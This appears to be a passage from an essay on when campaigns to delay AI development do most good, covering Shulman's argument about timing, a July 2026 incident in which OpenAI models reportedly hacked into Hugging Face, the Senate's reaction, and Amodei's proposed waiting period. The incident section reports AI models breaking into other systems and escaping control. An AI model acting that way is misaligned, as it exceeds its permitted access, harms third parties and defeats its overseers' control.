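| Value of each later month | Fall in the chance of a later delay that cancels the early gain |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 15 percentage points |
| 3 units | 5 points |
| 10 units | 1.5 points |
| 30 units | 0.5 points |

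These numbers are invented, and Shulman gave none. A value of 10 would be reasonable if AI let safety researchers do ten months of today's work in one month. Legislators and diplomats wouldn't speed up nearly as much. Four months is too short to pass a typical law, so for them a later month may be worth no more than one today. Late delay is therefore best for testing and fixing a dangerous model, and early delay is best for anything a parliament must approve.

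The initial chance of the later delay also matters. If it was 20%, a campaign could easily lower it by 1.5 points without anyone noticing. If it was 1%, the campaign could lose at most 0.4 units, which is less than the 0.6 it expects to gain. Someone who is sure that governments will never act in time therefore has little reason to save influence for later.

The history of other technologies gives little support to the fear that society will get only one pause. Cambridge extended its moratorium on gene splicing, and biologists followed their own moratorium with years of strict rules. If an early delay did rule out a later one, accepting six early months would mean giving up a chance of 40 units for a certain 6, which is worthwhile only if the chance of the later delay is below 15%.

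### Does asking use up influence?

With these numbers, even a small change in the chance of a later delay matters more than the months gained by an early one. Whether to campaign now therefore depends mostly on whether campaigning uses up influence or builds it.

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger argued in 2022 that people are wrong to think of influence as something to save up. He cited research on American presidents, whose victories in Congress tend to bring further victories and higher approval. When people see a group get its way, they start to treat it as influential.

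However, a party can win a policy and lose power as a result. Democrats passed Obamacare in March 2010 and lost 63 seats in the House of Representatives that November, but the law survived the later attempt to repeal it. That could be a good trade for campaigners who need one lasting rule more than a long career in politics.

Hubinger's argument is also about campaigns that succeed, and campaigns for a pause have mostly failed. If success builds influence, repeated failure probably reduces it, so campaigners should begin with requests that are likely to be granted. This is close to Shulman's own advice. But California's SB 1047 led to a weaker law even though it was vetoed, so asking for too much can still achieve something.

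Another reader of the exchange with Elmore doubted that campaigners have much choice about timing. This reader thought governments were very unlikely to pause AI unless the public started to care much more, and that something alarming would probably have to happen first. A pause would then come near the dangerous period whatever date campaigners preferred. If this is right, the 10% chance of an early pause is far too high, and nearly everything a campaign achieves now is preparation. Shulman's objection to winning too early would also hardly ever apply, though campaigners could still damage their credibility by asking for a pause early.

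### The Hugging Face attack as a warning event

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest thing so far to the event both sides expected. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reported on 22 July that OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common as models got better at hacking. Calls for new regulation began the same day, according to *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

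Companies reacted within weeks. Senator Sanders wrote in his August letter demanding a pause, reprinted by thezvi, that Anthropic and Meta had investigated their own models and found that some had escaped control in a similar way. He added that the Senate would act if the companies didn't. By then OpenAI was deliberately slowing its development. It had judged its Astra model to be at the "critical" level of danger in its safety rules and locked it down. But it had no interest in a long pause, and Altman still meant to release Astra soon.

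Republicans took up the matter too. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 10 September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described separate inquiries from senators of both parties and growing concern in Washington that AI could escape human control. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that Hawley chaired a hearing called "Rogue AI" on 30 September and that Altman declined to attend. On 29 September, a legal group asked a California court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". California filed its own suit on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported that month in *California sues OpenAI*.

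Shulman can fairly claim that evidence succeeded where petitions had failed, since OpenAI slowed down within weeks of the attack, while the 2023 letter had stopped nobody. But OpenAI had other reasons to slow down, as it had just damaged another company and could expect to be sued. Some of the change also began before July. On 4 June Anthropic published a report warning that AI might soon be able to improve itself, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called arguably that month's most important development. That month Amodei also wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that rules about transparency were no longer enough. He wanted binding regulation modelled on the agency that certifies aircraft. This early shift also fits Shulman's prediction that growing capabilities would persuade people, with or without an accident.

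Pause advocates can point to how senators interpreted the attack. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, notes that Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. Without them, he might have treated the attack as an ordinary computer crime. However, warnings from inside the companies, many only a few weeks old, probably influenced him more than protests did.

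The remedies people proposed fit the advocates' theory awkwardly. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, which he called "a standard doctrine of American law", and the legal group relied on an existing law about access to computers. Both chose something familiar, as *Explaining the Joke* would predict. But after more than three years of campaigning, a pause evidently wasn't familiar enough for most politicians to propose it, though Sanders was an exception. The fear of losing to China was also familiar, and Liu reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

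*Explaining the Joke* had also warned that each party would interpret new evidence to fit its existing opinions. Liberals would complain about greedy corporations, conservatives would talk about beating China, and neither would treat AI as dangerous in itself. This prediction was too pessimistic, at least about the Senate. Hawley and Sanders agree on very little, but both accused the companies of recklessness.

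Most polls hardly changed after the attack, which is evidence against expecting a warning event to set off mass protests. Most of the pressure in 2026 came from officials, employees and company leaders, who had read about the attack in detail.

In 2026, chief scientists signed a letter about slowing down, and senators from both parties wanted to hear about rogue AI. It therefore seems unlikely that earlier campaigns had seriously damaged the chance of a later delay. But events would have looked much the same if the pause letter had lowered that chance from 20% to 18%, or raised it to 22%. The drop to 18% would more than cancel the early gain, since a loss of 1.5 points would be enough to do so.

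### Amodei's plan for a waiting period

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a law on frontier AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- an assessment of the risks whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally
- compulsory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block both release and training
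- outside evaluators inside each company, with the access of an employee
- a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to improve the next one
- capability thresholds that block a model unless safety and security have improved to match

Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time. During the 14 days, Anthropic's staff can use the new model for safety and security work, but not for research meant to make later models more capable.

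Capabilities research wouldn't stop during the wait, because the company could still use its older models. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days delays the company by

w × (1 − 1/s).

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
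| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The delay is small while each new model speeds up research only a little, and approaches the full wait as AI takes over the work. Delays from successive models would add up to more. With a 90-day wait, four models that each doubled the speed of research would cause six months of delay, as much as the 2023 letter requested. The estimate assumes that developers can't prepare experiments during the wait and run them all afterwards, and that they can't avoid the rule by releasing many improvements that are each too small to count as a much more capable model.

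A rule like this has most of what Shulman wanted. It would cause the most delay when AI is automating research, and it would bind all the leading American companies at once. It should also bother sceptics very little, since anyone who thinks AI will never do much to speed up research should expect almost no delay, and customers could use the new model during the wait. Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, gives another reason. When people did most of the research, their slowness left gaps between models in which researchers could test each one and society could adapt. He wants companies and governments to create those gaps deliberately once automation has removed them.

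Anthropic's voluntary steps fit Shulman's advice less well. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei describing the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, it has used half its lead before the period when Shulman thinks a lead matters most. In return, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and is moving over 100 technical staff into safety and security work, on top of the dozens already moved. These benefits should last longer than the delay. But Anthropic could have moved the staff without delaying the model, and it calls its voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

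Pause advocates didn't get what they asked for. Amodei still writes that stopping or pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Yet he runs a leading developer and now wants the government to be able to block training, which would amount to a pause if safety research repeatedly failed to meet a required threshold. The White House has also shifted somewhat. Amodei writes that its *Accord on Super Intelligence* advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, though evaluators alone don't delay anything.

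The plan also assumes that developers would know how to use the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing the point, that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, a company could wait 90 days, complete every test it had planned, and then start using a dangerous model.

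A waiting period also has to become law before it can delay anything. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, even a bill that moved as quickly as California's SB 53 could take effect too late, so someone who agrees with Shulman about when delay is most valuable should already be pressing for one.
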